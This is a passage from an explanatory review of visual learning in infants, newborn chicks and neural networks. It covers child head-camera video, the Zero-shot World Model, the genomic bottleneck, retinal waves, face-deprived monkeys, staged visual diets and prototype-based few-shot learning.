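Even the head-camera videos in these collections come from hundreds of people in many homes, whereas a child learns from their own experience. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) therefore trained separate networks on video from individual SAYCam children, using 150 to 200 hours of unlabelled video for each. The networks developed high-level visual features without training on any other images. The most widely used recordings come from a child known as S. *Do Blind Spots Matter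 for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports 194 hours of these recordings and a labelled test set of 58,000 frames in 26 classes drawn from them. This test measures how well a network classifies things in one child's surroundings, a much narrower task than ImageNet.

Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained networks on video clips instead of still frames from one child's recordings. The networks could learn to recognise actions from a few labelled examples and could fill in missing stretches of video. They also learned more accurate and more robust features of objects than networks trained on still images from the same recordings. HVM-1 later showed the same advantage on the pooled video.

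Whether video comes from a child's or an adult's camera seems to matter less than one might expect. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) compared networks trained on equal lengths of child video (SAYCam) and adult video (Ego4D), and found very similar performance on ImageNet and its altered versions. This supports using adult video as a stand-in for child video, at least for tests of that kind.

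### The Zero-shot World Model

Aw and colleagues changed what the network learns from a small amount of video, rather than extrapolating to more. Their Zero-shot World Model (ZWM) is the ViT described earlier, which receives one whole video frame and a tenth of a later one, and predicts the rest of the later frame. "Zero-shot" means it performs its tasks without labelled examples of them.

The network sees all of the first frame but only a few patches of the second, which makes it separate what things look like from how they move. The first frame shows colours and textures, and the patches show where things have gone. If a patch of a cup's handle appears further to the left, the rest of the cup has probably moved left too. In a test on 100 internet videos, showing 1% of the second frame reduced the prediction error on the hidden parts by 65%, and showing 10% reduced it by 90%.

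After training, the researchers get answers from the network by making a small change to its input and comparing the two predictions:

1. To find where a point has moved, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame and run the network with and without the dot. The place where the two predictions differ most is where the point went.
2. To judge depth, they use pictures taken at the same moment by two cameras side by side, like two eyes, and track points from one picture to the other in the same way. Near points shift more than far ones.
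3. To outline an object, they move one patch of it by 25 to 35 pixels and keep the corners of the picture fixed, so that the change does not look like a movement of the camera. The network predicts a scene in which the whole object has moved. The pixels that moved belong to the object. The researchers repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

They also tested simple physical events, such as a hand pushing one object into another. The network is given the hand's final position and predicts what happens to the objects. A predicted frame counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame.

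The table compares the 170-million-weight version of ZWM with DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised network that learns from video by predicting the features of hidden regions. Each network appears twice, once trained on large mixed collections (about 7,000 hours of video for ZWM) and once on BabyView's 868 hours. The motion score is the share of points that the network places close to the right spot, averaged over five tolerances. The depth score is the share of pairs of points that it orders correctly by depth, where guessing gives 50%. The object score is the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, where 1 is a perfect match.

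| Network and training data | Motion | Depth | Objects | Physical events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZWM, large collection | 0.713 | 98.1% | 0.522 | 98% |
| ZWM, BabyView | 0.616 | 94.2% | 0.496 | 94% |
| V-JEPA 2, large collection | 0.293 | 46.6% | 0.252 | 96% |
| V-JEPA 2, BabyView | 0.215 | 68.0% | 0.373 | 37% |
| DINOv3, large collection | 0.375 | 63.1% | 0.484 | not tested |
| DINOv3, BabyView | 0.349 | 72.8% | 0.484 | not tested |

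On the children's video, ZWM came close to networks that had learned from labels for a single task. The best of these scored 0.625 for motion when limited, like ZWM, to two frames, and a widely used network for outlining objects, trained on labelled photographs, scored 0.506. V-JEPA 2 lost the most from the change in training data. Its score on physical events dropped from 96% to 37%, which is worse than guessing, and it also got worse at tracking motion. Aw and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the networks' features to predict activity in the higher visual areas of people and monkeys. V-JEPA 2's best score fell by 10.4% after training on BabyView, and ZWM's fell by about 2%.

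However, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 both judged depth better after training on the children's video, and V-JEPA 2 also outlined objects better. DINOv3's score for outlining objects stayed the same at this image size. With images twice as wide and high, it fell from 0.568 to 0.519, which is still above ZWM's 0.496 at the smaller size. ZWM lost about a seventh of its motion score. Its strongest result is therefore how well it performs after training on only 868 hours of video, since its scores did not hold up better than the other models' on every task.

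ZWM's scores depend partly on how the researchers extract its answers. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 have no such procedure, so the researchers compared features between frames and took the best match. When they used this matching method on ZWM too, its scores on the children's video fell to 0.526 for motion, 87.2% for depth and 0.417 for objects. It still beat the other two on motion and depth, but fell behind DINOv3 on objects. The lopsided training also helps, since a version that saw only 10% of both frames scored 71.8% on depth with the researchers' own procedure, against 94.2% for the standard version.

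ZWM learns a lot from little video partly because its designers built in an assumption about time and a set of short programs for querying the network. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied something similar, since programs this short would fit in a genome, and that infants would still learn what objects look like from experience. This view falls between the position that general learning methods are enough and the position that infants are born with concepts of objects. The results show that such a design can work, but not that infants use it.

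The researchers also trained ZWM on 132 hours of recordings from one child aged 9 to 30 months, equal to about 13 days of experience at ten waking hours a day. On most tasks, the network did about as well as the one trained on all 34 children. It also did about as well when it went through the recordings once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within a five-minute, half-hour or one-day window. Children have to learn in sequence, but networks often forget earlier material when they do.

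None of these tasks involves naming what an object is. ZWM can find the edges of a cup without having a category for cups, and Aw and colleagues say that their work leaves open where such categories come from. ZWM also cannot keep track of an object that goes out of sight, because it handles only two frames at a time. The same video does contain information about categories, since V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView identified 53% of ImageNet pictures correctly on its first guess after the researchers fitted a readout with labels. Speech is one possible source of labels for a child. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes an earlier network that learned to connect some words with objects from 61 hours of one SAYCam child's recordings, but adds that the robustness of such learning remains in question.

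### A few objects seen many times

Young children see the same few objects again and again. In *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025) asked how children can generalise from so few examples. They started from a diary the psychologist Mervis kept of her one-year-old son. Nearly everything the boy knew as a "duck" was one of three objects: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Infants nevertheless apply the word to ducks they have never seen.

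Ramirez and colleagues analysed head-camera images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months, and identified every individual bottle, bowl, cup, spoon, chair, table, door and window. For the average category, the most common object accounted for 48% of an infant's views of that category, and the three most common for 78%. An infant saw the same cup upright, upside down, on the floor and half hidden, so some pairs of images of it were nearly the same and others very different. The researchers call this pattern "lumpy" because it has dense clusters of similar images with some links between the clusters.

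To test whether lumpiness could help, the researchers built two small sets of labelled images, one of 1,500 photographs of animal faces and one of 3,600 computer-generated views of objects. Each set had a lumpy version, in which a few individuals supplied most of the images, and a uniform version, in which all individuals supplied about the same number. Two CNNs and a small ViT, trained from random weights, recognised new individuals better after the lumpy version in every comparison, by 3.8 points on average. The gain is small, but a set dominated by a few objects would normally be expected to do worse. The experiment used clear labels and does not separate the effect of repeating a few objects from the effect of seeing them in many positions. The researchers have not yet tested infants with lumpy and uniform sets.

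Infants also see objects differently from the adults around them. *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views* (2021) found that the views of objects that infants attend to are more diverse than their parents' views. The psychologist Chen Yu, interviewed in Oppenheimer's *Baby Geniuses* (2026), noticed in early recordings that babies often could not see what a parent was pointing at, partly because they are smaller. Adult video may therefore be a poor substitute for children's video in studying how children learn about single objects, even if it does as well for ImageNet.

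The order of the experience may help too. Indiana University reports that the video infants record changes from slow to fast as they grow, and that networks trained in this order later recognise things better. Infants' visual experience also changes as their eyesight gradually sharpens.

Unlike the eye, a head camera also records the whole scene in equal detail. Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, tried to correct for this in Ego4D. They had measurements of the wearer's gaze for 45 hours of the video and used a program to predict it for the rest. They then cropped each of 64 million frames to the area around the gaze point. In one pass through these crops, without labels, a network learned to give similar outputs for moments up to a few seconds apart. The comparison network learned from whole frames and did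 not use time.

Recognition of individual objects improved most. On a test with 100 household objects photographed from all sides, a ResNet improved from 64.5% to 80.1% and a ViT from 79.2% to 86.9%. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the ResNet went from 49.5% to 49.6% and the ViT from 49.5% to 49.9%. A network that follows the gaze learns that different views belong to the same cup, but this helps it little in grouping different cups together. The Ego4D recordings cover about five months of experience, so grouping might improve with more video.

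### Chicks raised with a single object

Researchers can record only a sample of what children see, but they can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. Chicks can walk on their first day, need no parent, and become attached to the first object they see, which they then prefer to stay near. Researchers can use this preference to test recognition without training or rewarding the chicks.

*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used results from 35 chicks that one of the researchers, Justin Wood, had raised earlier. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a computer-generated shape on one of the screens, turning back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed this object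 and the other showed an object the chick had never seen. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks recognised it from all the new angles, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from the view they were raised with than the unfamiliar object's image did.

Pandey and colleagues then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated animal moved around in it and recorded what it saw. The researchers used 10,000 of these images from each rearing condition to train CNNs without labels. They fitted a readout to distinguish the two objects and tested it on viewing angles not used in fitting. Accuracy ranged from 68.5% to 82.6% across five training methods, compared with 50% for guessing.

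Built-in assumptions explain part of this performance. With random weights and a fitted readout, a 10-layer CNN scored 60.1% and a 34-layer CNN scored 76.1%. Training raised the small network to 88.9% but added only about 4 points to the large one. Here too, design and training could partly replace each other. The researchers also trained ViTs to give similar outputs for images close together in time. This training improved the ViTs greatly, and they matched or exceeded the chicks, though CNNs trained the same way did slightly better. Nearly all the networks that learned from the timing of images also performed worse at the same angles as the chicks.

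Other experiments have found that chicks do not learn to recognise an object from new angles if it moves too fast or in jumps during their first week. This is some evidence that chicks rely on the same kind of time-based signal as these networks.

The best CNN stopped improving at about 20,000 images, and the largest training set had 80,000. If the chick's visual system takes in one image every tenth of a second, as some researchers propose, a chick that sleeps half the time receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The largest training set then corresponds to about four hours of life. By this estimate, the networks needed no more input than the chicks had.

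The comparison still favours the networks in one respect. The chicks never received labels and saw the second object only during the tests, while the readout learned from labelled images of both objects at 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The networks remained above chance when the readout learned from only one range. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the labels and measured how well a network could redraw each object after learning only from the first one. A CNN and three of the four ViTs redrew the familiar object more accurately, as they should if they recognised it. But judging by the reported statistics, the difference for the CNN was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, so comparing its accuracy on one image of each object would identify the familiar one less than 60% of the time.

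The chamber may also have mattered less than the experiment's design suggests. When the researchers trained the same networks on an equal number of images from adults' head cameras, in ordinary surroundings, seven of the eleven did better on the chicks' test, two did worse and two showed no difference. Telling two objects apart from new angles is a simple task that a network can learn from almost any moving view of a three-dimensional world. The experiment did not test whether experience with one object is enough to learn the many categories that a child knows.

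## What the visual system has before it learns

Chicks and children do not start life with random weights, but people have long disputed how much structure the brain has before it sees anything. Nativists hold that much of the mind's structure is innate, and empiricists hold that most of it comes from experience. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) counts Plato and Kant as nativists, and Aristotle and John Locke, who coined the phrase "blank slate", as empiricists.

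Aw and colleagues distinguish innate content from innate machinery, and this distinction shows how both sides can be right about the same ability. A baby that knew what a face looks like before seeing one would have innate content. A baby that knew nothing about faces would still have innate machinery if its brain sent the centre of its view to a fixed patch of cortex and strengthened connections between cells that fire together. It would learn faces quickly because people keep leaning over its cot.

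Natural selection can favor built-in assumptions of either kind. Zador compares two species that become equally capable as adults, one born with 98% of its adult performance and the other with 50%, which needs a month to learn the rest. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive to breed. Learning is useful when the surroundings change too quickly for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. By the same reasoning, evolution could build in assumptions that hold in every scene, such as that nearby points usually belong to the same surface, but each child would have to learn what cups and letters look like. Like Hernandez-Garcia, Zador compares training a network to evolution, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as supervised learning.

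### The genomic bottleneck

The genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. Zador's argument for this is a short calculation:

- The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections.
- Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits.
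- A full list therefore takes 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The human genome would be too small to list the brain's connections even under more generous assumptions. If every neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, identifying each target would take 13 bits and the list would be 200,000 times too long. *Lost in translation* allows a single bit for each connection, which still makes the list about 17,000 times too long. The worm *C. elegans* has a genome large enough for such a list. It holds some 200 million bits, and the worm's 302 neurons allow only about 91,000 possible connections.

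Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring, not the wiring itself. *Lost in translation* further concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. This second conclusion follows only for wiring that no short rule can produce. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes a few bits and specifies an identical grid of any size.

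In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a network's wiring a short rule can encode. They gave each unit in a large network a binary label representing the marker molecules on a neuron's surface. A second, much smaller network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can regenerate all the large network's weights. They trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated the cycle.

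For handwritten digits, about 2,000 numbers were enough to regenerate a network of about 600,000 weights. The rebuilt network classified 94% of new digits correctly with no further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. A network rebuilt from roughly 600 numbers still classified 79% correctly. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a CNN of 1.4 million weights scored 76% after being compressed 92-fold, compared with 89% when fully trained. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes compressed networks that did as well as directly trained ones on two abstract tasks.

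So a compact rule can encode content, including what a 7 looks like. However, a human genome would need far greater compression, and the rule did not have to encode the CNN's convolutional design. The rebuilt networks started with a higher score but then improved at the same rate as networks that had reached that score by ordinary training.

The compressed rules for the first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network helped a new network learn to read house numbers, more than copying those layers directly did. The rules for the last two layers made learning worse than starting from random weights. Early layers respond to features that most images share, while late layers are specific to a set of categories. If the same holds for brains, evolved wiring is most useful in the early visual stages, and the later ones are better left to experience.

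### Maps and waves before sight

Much of what primates have at birth fits that description. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reviews how the cortex acquires its layout. Genes such as *Emx2* and *Pax6* are active in graded amounts across the developing cortex, and these gradients determine where the visual, motor and auditory areas lie. Other molecular gradients give each area a map, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina. V1 projects a mirror image of its map to the cortex beside it, and that area does the same to the next. Repeating this one rule could therefore lay out many areas with little genetic information.

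Newborn monkeys and people already have these maps throughout visual cortex, along with a hierarchy in which each cell takes input from a small group of cells in the map before it, much like a small filter in a CNN. Ayzenberg and Behrmann add in *Development of visual object recognition* that V1 cells in newborn monkeys already respond to edges at particular orientations and to differences between the two eyes' views. Newborn babies can tell simple shapes apart and recognise one when it is tilted in depth. But the higher areas mature more slowly, and at four months the human brain still has very few feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones.

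Some of this structure depends on activity that starts before the animal can see. Bursts of spontaneous firing, called retinal waves, spread across the developing retina. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* lists turtles, chicks, rats, mice, ferrets, cats and monkeys among the animals in which researchers have observed them. Researchers infer the waves' role in people from these species. Mice open their eyes about two weeks after birth, and *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes three stages of waves before then. In the second stage, a wave occurs roughly once a minute. The waves also reach the brain. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that their starting point and direction match in V1 and in the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain.

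Neighbouring retinal cells fire together during a wave, while distant ones fire at different times. A learning rule that strengthens connections between cells active at the same time can therefore sharpen a map before the animal has seen anything, with the waves serving as training data that the body generates itself.

Experiments on mice show that some of the wiring present before sight needs the waves and some doesn't. Mice without one type of receptor have greatly reduced early waves, and *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* found that their retinas lost almost all selectivity for horizontal motion. Removing visual experience had little effect on this selectivity. In contrast, *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* found that neither reduced waves nor rearing in the dark changed how the retina organises its responses to orientation.

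Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, asked whether retinal waves could produce the layout of a newborn's visual system in a network that lacks it. They simulated up to 160,000 images of chick retinal waves and trained small vision transformers (ViTs) to give similar outputs for images within the same 300 milliseconds. Before training, the networks were not selective for edges, and they grouped objects by colour. Afterwards, the early layers were sensitive to the orientation of lines, the later layers grouped new objects by shape, and units in later layers drew on larger areas of the image. Training on more wave images strengthened these effects.

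Pandey and colleagues interpret their result as support for theories in which the brain adapts to its prenatal input without genes instructing its organisation. The experiment does show that a newborn's visual layout need not be specified in advance. But genes build the retina that makes the waves, and the researchers supplied the learning rule. The result therefore supports the idea that the visual system has innate machinery for learning but doesn't need innate content. The network's grouping by shape is weaker evidence than it seems, because the waves carry no colour and so gave the network no reason to use it.

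### Twelve categories at two months

The case for innate content would be strongest if babies had categories before they had much chance to learn them. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 130 awake infants aged about two months and got usable data from 101. They scanned about half of the infants again at nine months, and also tested 17 adults. The infants saw 36 pictures, three from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees, food, towels and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces because people may have special mechanisms for them.

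The study measured similarity, so it has no accuracy score to compare with a network's. For every pair of pictures, the researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were, producing a 36-by-36 table. They then correlated the infants' table with the adults'. In early visual cortex, the correlation was 0.79 at both two and nine months. In ventral cortex, the high-level region where adults represent categories, it rose from 0.58 at two months to 0.65 at nine. In the lateral object area, which in adults responds more to whole objects than to scrambled ones, it was only 0.12 at two months and 0.30 at nine.

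At two months, pictures from the same category already produced similar patterns in ventral cortex, even after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. The separation of animate from inanimate things was faint at first but grew quickly, with a correlation of 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. Heather Kosakowski, a researcher quoted in The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, takes the findings to mean that infant and adult representations are more alike than scientists had thought. The findings describe infants as a group, however, because the patterns of any two infants agreed so weakly that the structure appears only when the researchers average thousands of pairs.

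O'Doherty and colleagues also ran the 36 pictures through AlexNet. A trained AlexNet matched the infants' brains better than an untrained one, and ventral cortex best matched the trained network's deep layers. The result was similar when the network had learned without labels, as a baby must. A network can therefore learn features like those in the infant brain by training on images, but this doesn't show that the infants learned them.

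The infants in the study may have had enough time to learn the categories. At their average age of 2.4 months, an infant has been awake for about 840 hours, based on the 11.5 hours a day that Huber and colleagues give for the first year. That is almost as long as the 868 hours of children's video from which the Zero-shot World Model learned to outline objects, although a young infant sees much less sharply than a camera. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the categories come from rapid learning or from a mechanism present at birth, and suggest a combination. Scanning babies in their first days could help separate the two.

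### Monkeys raised without faces

Faces are the strongest candidate for innate content. Adults have areas that respond more to faces than to other things, in much the same place in everyone, and damage to these areas causes lasting trouble with faces. Newborns tend to look at face-like patterns. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (2018) describes scans of infants aged four to six months in which future face areas responded more to films of faces than to films of natural scenes. Arcaro and Livingstone reply that the films may have differed in simpler ways, such as how much moved and where. In the young macaques they studied, future face areas responded more to films of faces than to films of scenes early on, but a preference for faces over objects appeared only later.

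In an earlier experiment, reported in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques that never saw a face. The monkeys' caretakers wore welders' masks, handled and played with them several times a day, and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogate mothers. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the three could hear and smell them.

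Macaques raised normally have four or five patches of face-selective cortex by about 200 days of age. In scans made after that age, the three monkeys raised without seeing faces had weak, inconsistent or no face selectivity. They did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, and normal maps of the visual field. Their hand patches were larger than those of the other monkeys, averaging 311 selective points against 202. When free to look anywhere, normally raised monkeys looked most at faces, while the deprived monkeys looked at hands.

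Arcaro and Livingstone conclude that the brain starts with a map, not a face area. On their account, cells that serve the centre of gaze respond best to short, curved contours. Faces are full of such contours, and babies look straight at them, so the same part of the map repeatedly receives faces and comes to respond most strongly to them. This explains why the face area is in the same place in everybody without assuming an inherited idea of a face. The account also covers categories that evolution cannot have prepared the brain for. Monkeys trained to tell written symbols apart developed symbol areas in consistent places, literate people have a region for text, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have one for its characters.

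Three animals is a small sample, and Arcaro and colleagues note that experience may be needed either to form a face area or to maintain one. An innate area that is lost without use would produce the same scans. Zador also cites monkeys that were raised without seeing faces but preferred them at first sight, which conflicts with the preference for hands. A crude innate attraction to face-like patterns could exist without any face area in the cortex. Ayzenberg and Behrmann describe a proposal that structures below the cortex control newborns' visual recognition.

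In *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023) taught people who had been blind from early life to recognise simple faces that a device had converted into sound. These sounds activated the left fusiform face area more than the sounds for houses and other shapes did. The area can therefore come to respond to faces without visual experience of them, which suggests that its location depends partly on innate connections. The participants didn't necessarily have an innate idea of a face, since they had received training and had presumably touched faces.

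A network can develop face-selective units without seeing faces. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training set. The network still sorted and distinguished faces about as well as before, and some of its units preferred faces, though less exclusively than after normal training. The monkeys did not show this effect. One possible reason is that the network had more features to reuse because it learned from a large collection of varied photographs, while the monkeys saw only the inside of one room.

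### Children who gain sight late

Nobody could deprive a child of sight for an experiment, but some children are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens, and are treated only years later. *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* describes a programme in India that finds such children and had operated on more than 400 of them when the article appeared. These children can already talk and follow instructions when they begin to see, so researchers can watch their visual skills develop and ask the children about them.

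*Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* summarises a comparison of 23 children treated for congenital cataracts with 57 children with normal sight. Each child saw a man's face looking toward one side of a screen, then touched a balloon that appeared on that side or the other. Children with normal sight responded faster when the balloon appeared on the side the man was looking toward, even when the researchers blurred the pictures to match the treated children's eyesight. His gaze did not help the treated children, though they could see his eyes well enough. The researchers concluded that gaze following either requires relevant experience during a critical period or develops slowly after long blindness.

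A critical period would itself be an innate mechanism, because it determines when learning is possible. However, the test concerns the use of a face as a social signal, so we can learn little from it about naming objects such as cups. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* notes that there are still few studies of vision after cataract surgery.

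### Blurred first, sharp later

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour and poor contrast, and all three improve over months and years. Some researchers think this sequence helps vision develop. Part of the evidence comes from children who have cataract surgery early, because they miss the usual blurred phase and begin with fairly sharp vision. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, cite findings that such children can tell faces apart by their details but miss changes in the arrangement of the features. They also cite children who began to see with mature colour vision and recognised grey pictures much less well than coloured ones. These children had also lost early visual experience altogether, so the findings cannot separate the effect of missing blur from that of missing input.

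Networks allow a cleaner test. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, compiled measurements of human eyesight from birth to 25 years and altered training images to match. Early images were blurred and nearly grey. To imitate poor contrast vision, the program split each image into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine, and deleted those too weak for a person of the simulated age to see. Sharpness, contrast and colour increased as training went on. All the tests used normal images.

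With 1.5 million labelled photographs in 565 categories, an ordinary ResNet reached 63.0% accuracy and had a shape bias of 34%, meaning it followed shape in 34% of decisions where shape and texture conflicted. One version of the staged training gave 65.0% accuracy and a shape bias of 70%. Another lost 4.3 points of accuracy but had a shape bias of 83%, close to the 88% of young children. This second version was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on photographs with severe added noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on those with severe faults such as heavy compression.

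Lu and colleagues then showed a network the same kinds of degraded image in random order. It relied less on shape than one that saw them in the order of childhood development. Changing contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone, although earlier work had concentrated on blur. Strong, broad patterns carry an object's overall outline, and many of the weak ones carry texture, so removing the weak ones early leaves the network with mostly outlines to learn from. The researchers chose their settings partly by the shape test, which may have inflated the shape scores. The gains on damaged photographs are more independent evidence, and shape bias also rose in eight other network designs, including ViTs.

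Lu and colleagues' main experiments used labels, but Cai and colleagues trained without them in CATDiet, which combines colour, acuity and temporality. The network starts with blurred images that have little colour, and the images become sharper and more colourful over five stages. It also learns to give similar outputs for neighbouring frames of a video. The training videos, from the CO3D collection, circle around single objects from 10 categories. Cai and colleagues measured robustness as a normalised error over 15 kinds of image damage, where lower is better. For colour alone, the error was 84.8% when colour increased in the natural order, 87.3% when the order was shuffled, 90.8% with full colour throughout and 94.1% in the reverse order. Combining all three parts gave an error of 72.0%.

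In a second version, CombDiet, the staged input takes up the first 30% of training, followed by ordinary self-supervised training with heavy augmentation. The network learns to match neighbouring frames throughout. Cai and colleagues trained the network on about 35,000 frames from the SAYCam recordings of the child S. The table shows the change from standard training to CombDiet for two self-supervised methods, DINO and SimCLR. Unlike DINO, SimCLR also pushes the outputs for different images apart. The ImageNet test used 15 categories that also appear in the child's video.

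| Network | Child's video, accuracy (%) | Same, damaged, error (%) | ImageNet, accuracy (%) | Same, damaged, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, SimCLR | 48.8 → 54.5 | 86.9 → 79.0 | 63.2 → 63.7 | 77.0 → 71.5 |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 54.9 → 63.0 | 85.7 → 77.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 | 71.3 → 64.8 |
| ViT, DINO | 54.6 → 55.1 | 79.6 → 76.0 | 68.0 → 66.1 | 70.2 → 70.3 |
| ResNet, DINO | 52.6 → 59.9 | 91.8 → 80.4 | 74.9 → 75.9 | 77.4 → 66.7 |

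Robustness improved in seven of the eight comparisons, and the largest loss on clean images was 1.9 points. Recognition of plain silhouettes rose for one network, fell for another and stayed the same for two. The standard networks also did not match neighbouring frames, so the gains in the table combine the effects of that matching assumption and the staged images.

Cai and colleagues suggest that depth perception in infants is learned, because their networks developed it during training. This result shows only that depth perception can be learned, and newborn monkeys already have cells tuned to the differences between the two eyes' views.

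*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that networks become robust when simple cues such as texture and colour are unreliable early in learning, because the network then does not come to depend on them. Blur and low contrast would be only one way to make these cues unreliable. If so, a child's poor eyesight helps because it hides the easy cues at first, and a timetable for the growth of the eye and brain is enough to produce the effect. Such a timetable is innate but contains no information about any object. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the timetable mainly improved robustness, and the network still needed 1.5 million labelled photographs to reach about the same accuracy on clean images.

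## Learning a new category or visual rule from a few examples

Inherited wiring and gradually sharpening eyesight help a learner that does not yet see well, but an adult who meets a new kind of animal already sees well. Someone seeing a coati, a long-nosed relative of the raccoon, for the first time only has to work out which visible features go with the new name. Learning a new category this way, from one or a handful of examples, is called few-shot learning. The fair comparison for that adult is a network already pretrained on millions or billions of images.

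### Averaging the features of a few examples

A pretrained network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often about 2,000, called its features. In the simplest few-shot method, prototype learning, the network is not trained further. The program averages the features of the few labelled examples of each new category to get that category's prototype, then assigns each new photograph to the category with the nearest prototype.

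Suppose a network has only two features. Two photographs of coatis give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two of numbats, striped Australian marsupials, give (0, 6) and (4, 4). Averaging each pair gives the prototypes, (5, 2) for coatis and (2, 5) for numbats. A new photograph gives (4, 3). Its distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 from the coati prototype and √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 from the numbat prototype, so the method labels it "coati". Copying the label of the nearest single photograph would have given "numbat", because the numbat at (4, 4) is 1 away and both coatis are 2 away. Averaging reduces the effect of one odd example.

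In this example, the rule amounts to answering "coati" whenever the first feature is larger than the second. With 2,000 features, the rule is still a weighted sum and a threshold, which a single neuron could compute. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) model few-shot learning in the brain this way, with one neuron reading the activity of IT, the last area of the ventral stream. They report that other common rules, including nearest neighbour, did no better than prototypes. The features matter much more than the rule, since the same approach works poorly on raw pixels or on the outputs of an untrained network.

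### What the error depends on

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out how often the method should fail. For a new picture from category a, when the only alternative is category b, the main terms are:

error = H(SNR), where SNR = ½ × (S + B/m) / √(1/(D × m) + O_b/m + O_a)

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. H(x) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds x, so H(0) is 50%, H(1) is 16% and H(2) is 2.3%. The number of examples per category is m. The other quantities describe the two clouds of points that the categories form in feature space:

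- S is the squared distance between the centres of the clouds, divided by the squared spread of a. The spread is the typical distance of a picture from its category's centre.
- B compares the two spreads. It is the squared spread of b divided by that of a, minus 1, so it is zero when they are equal.
- D is the effective number of directions in which the pictures of a vary.
- O_a and O_b measure how much of each category's variation lies along the line that joins the two centres.

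When S = 0.5 and the spreads are equal, the centres are only 0.7 spreads apart, so a typical picture lies farther from its own category's centre than the two centres lie from each other. Even so, if D = 30 and both overlaps are 0.01, one example of each category gives an SNR of 0.25 ÷ √0.0533 ≈ 1.08 and an error of 14%. The error falls to 3.4% with five examples and would level off at 0.6% with unlimited examples, because the term O_a does not shrink as m grows.

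The method works despite the overlapping clouds because a new picture and an old example usually deviate from their centre in unrelated directions. The more directions there are, the less often the deviations line up. If D were 10 instead of 30, the error after one example would rise to 24%. Extra dimensions hurt a learner that assumes only gradual change, because it must fill the space with examples, but a prototype learner only has to locate two centres.

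Unequal spreads make the errors lopsided. If the pictures in category a are spread twice as widely as those in b, B is −0.75, and the top of the fraction is negative after one example. More than half of the pictures in a would be labelled b, because the single example of a probably lies far from the centre of a and so from most of its other pictures. With five examples, B's effect on the top of the fraction would be a fifth as large.

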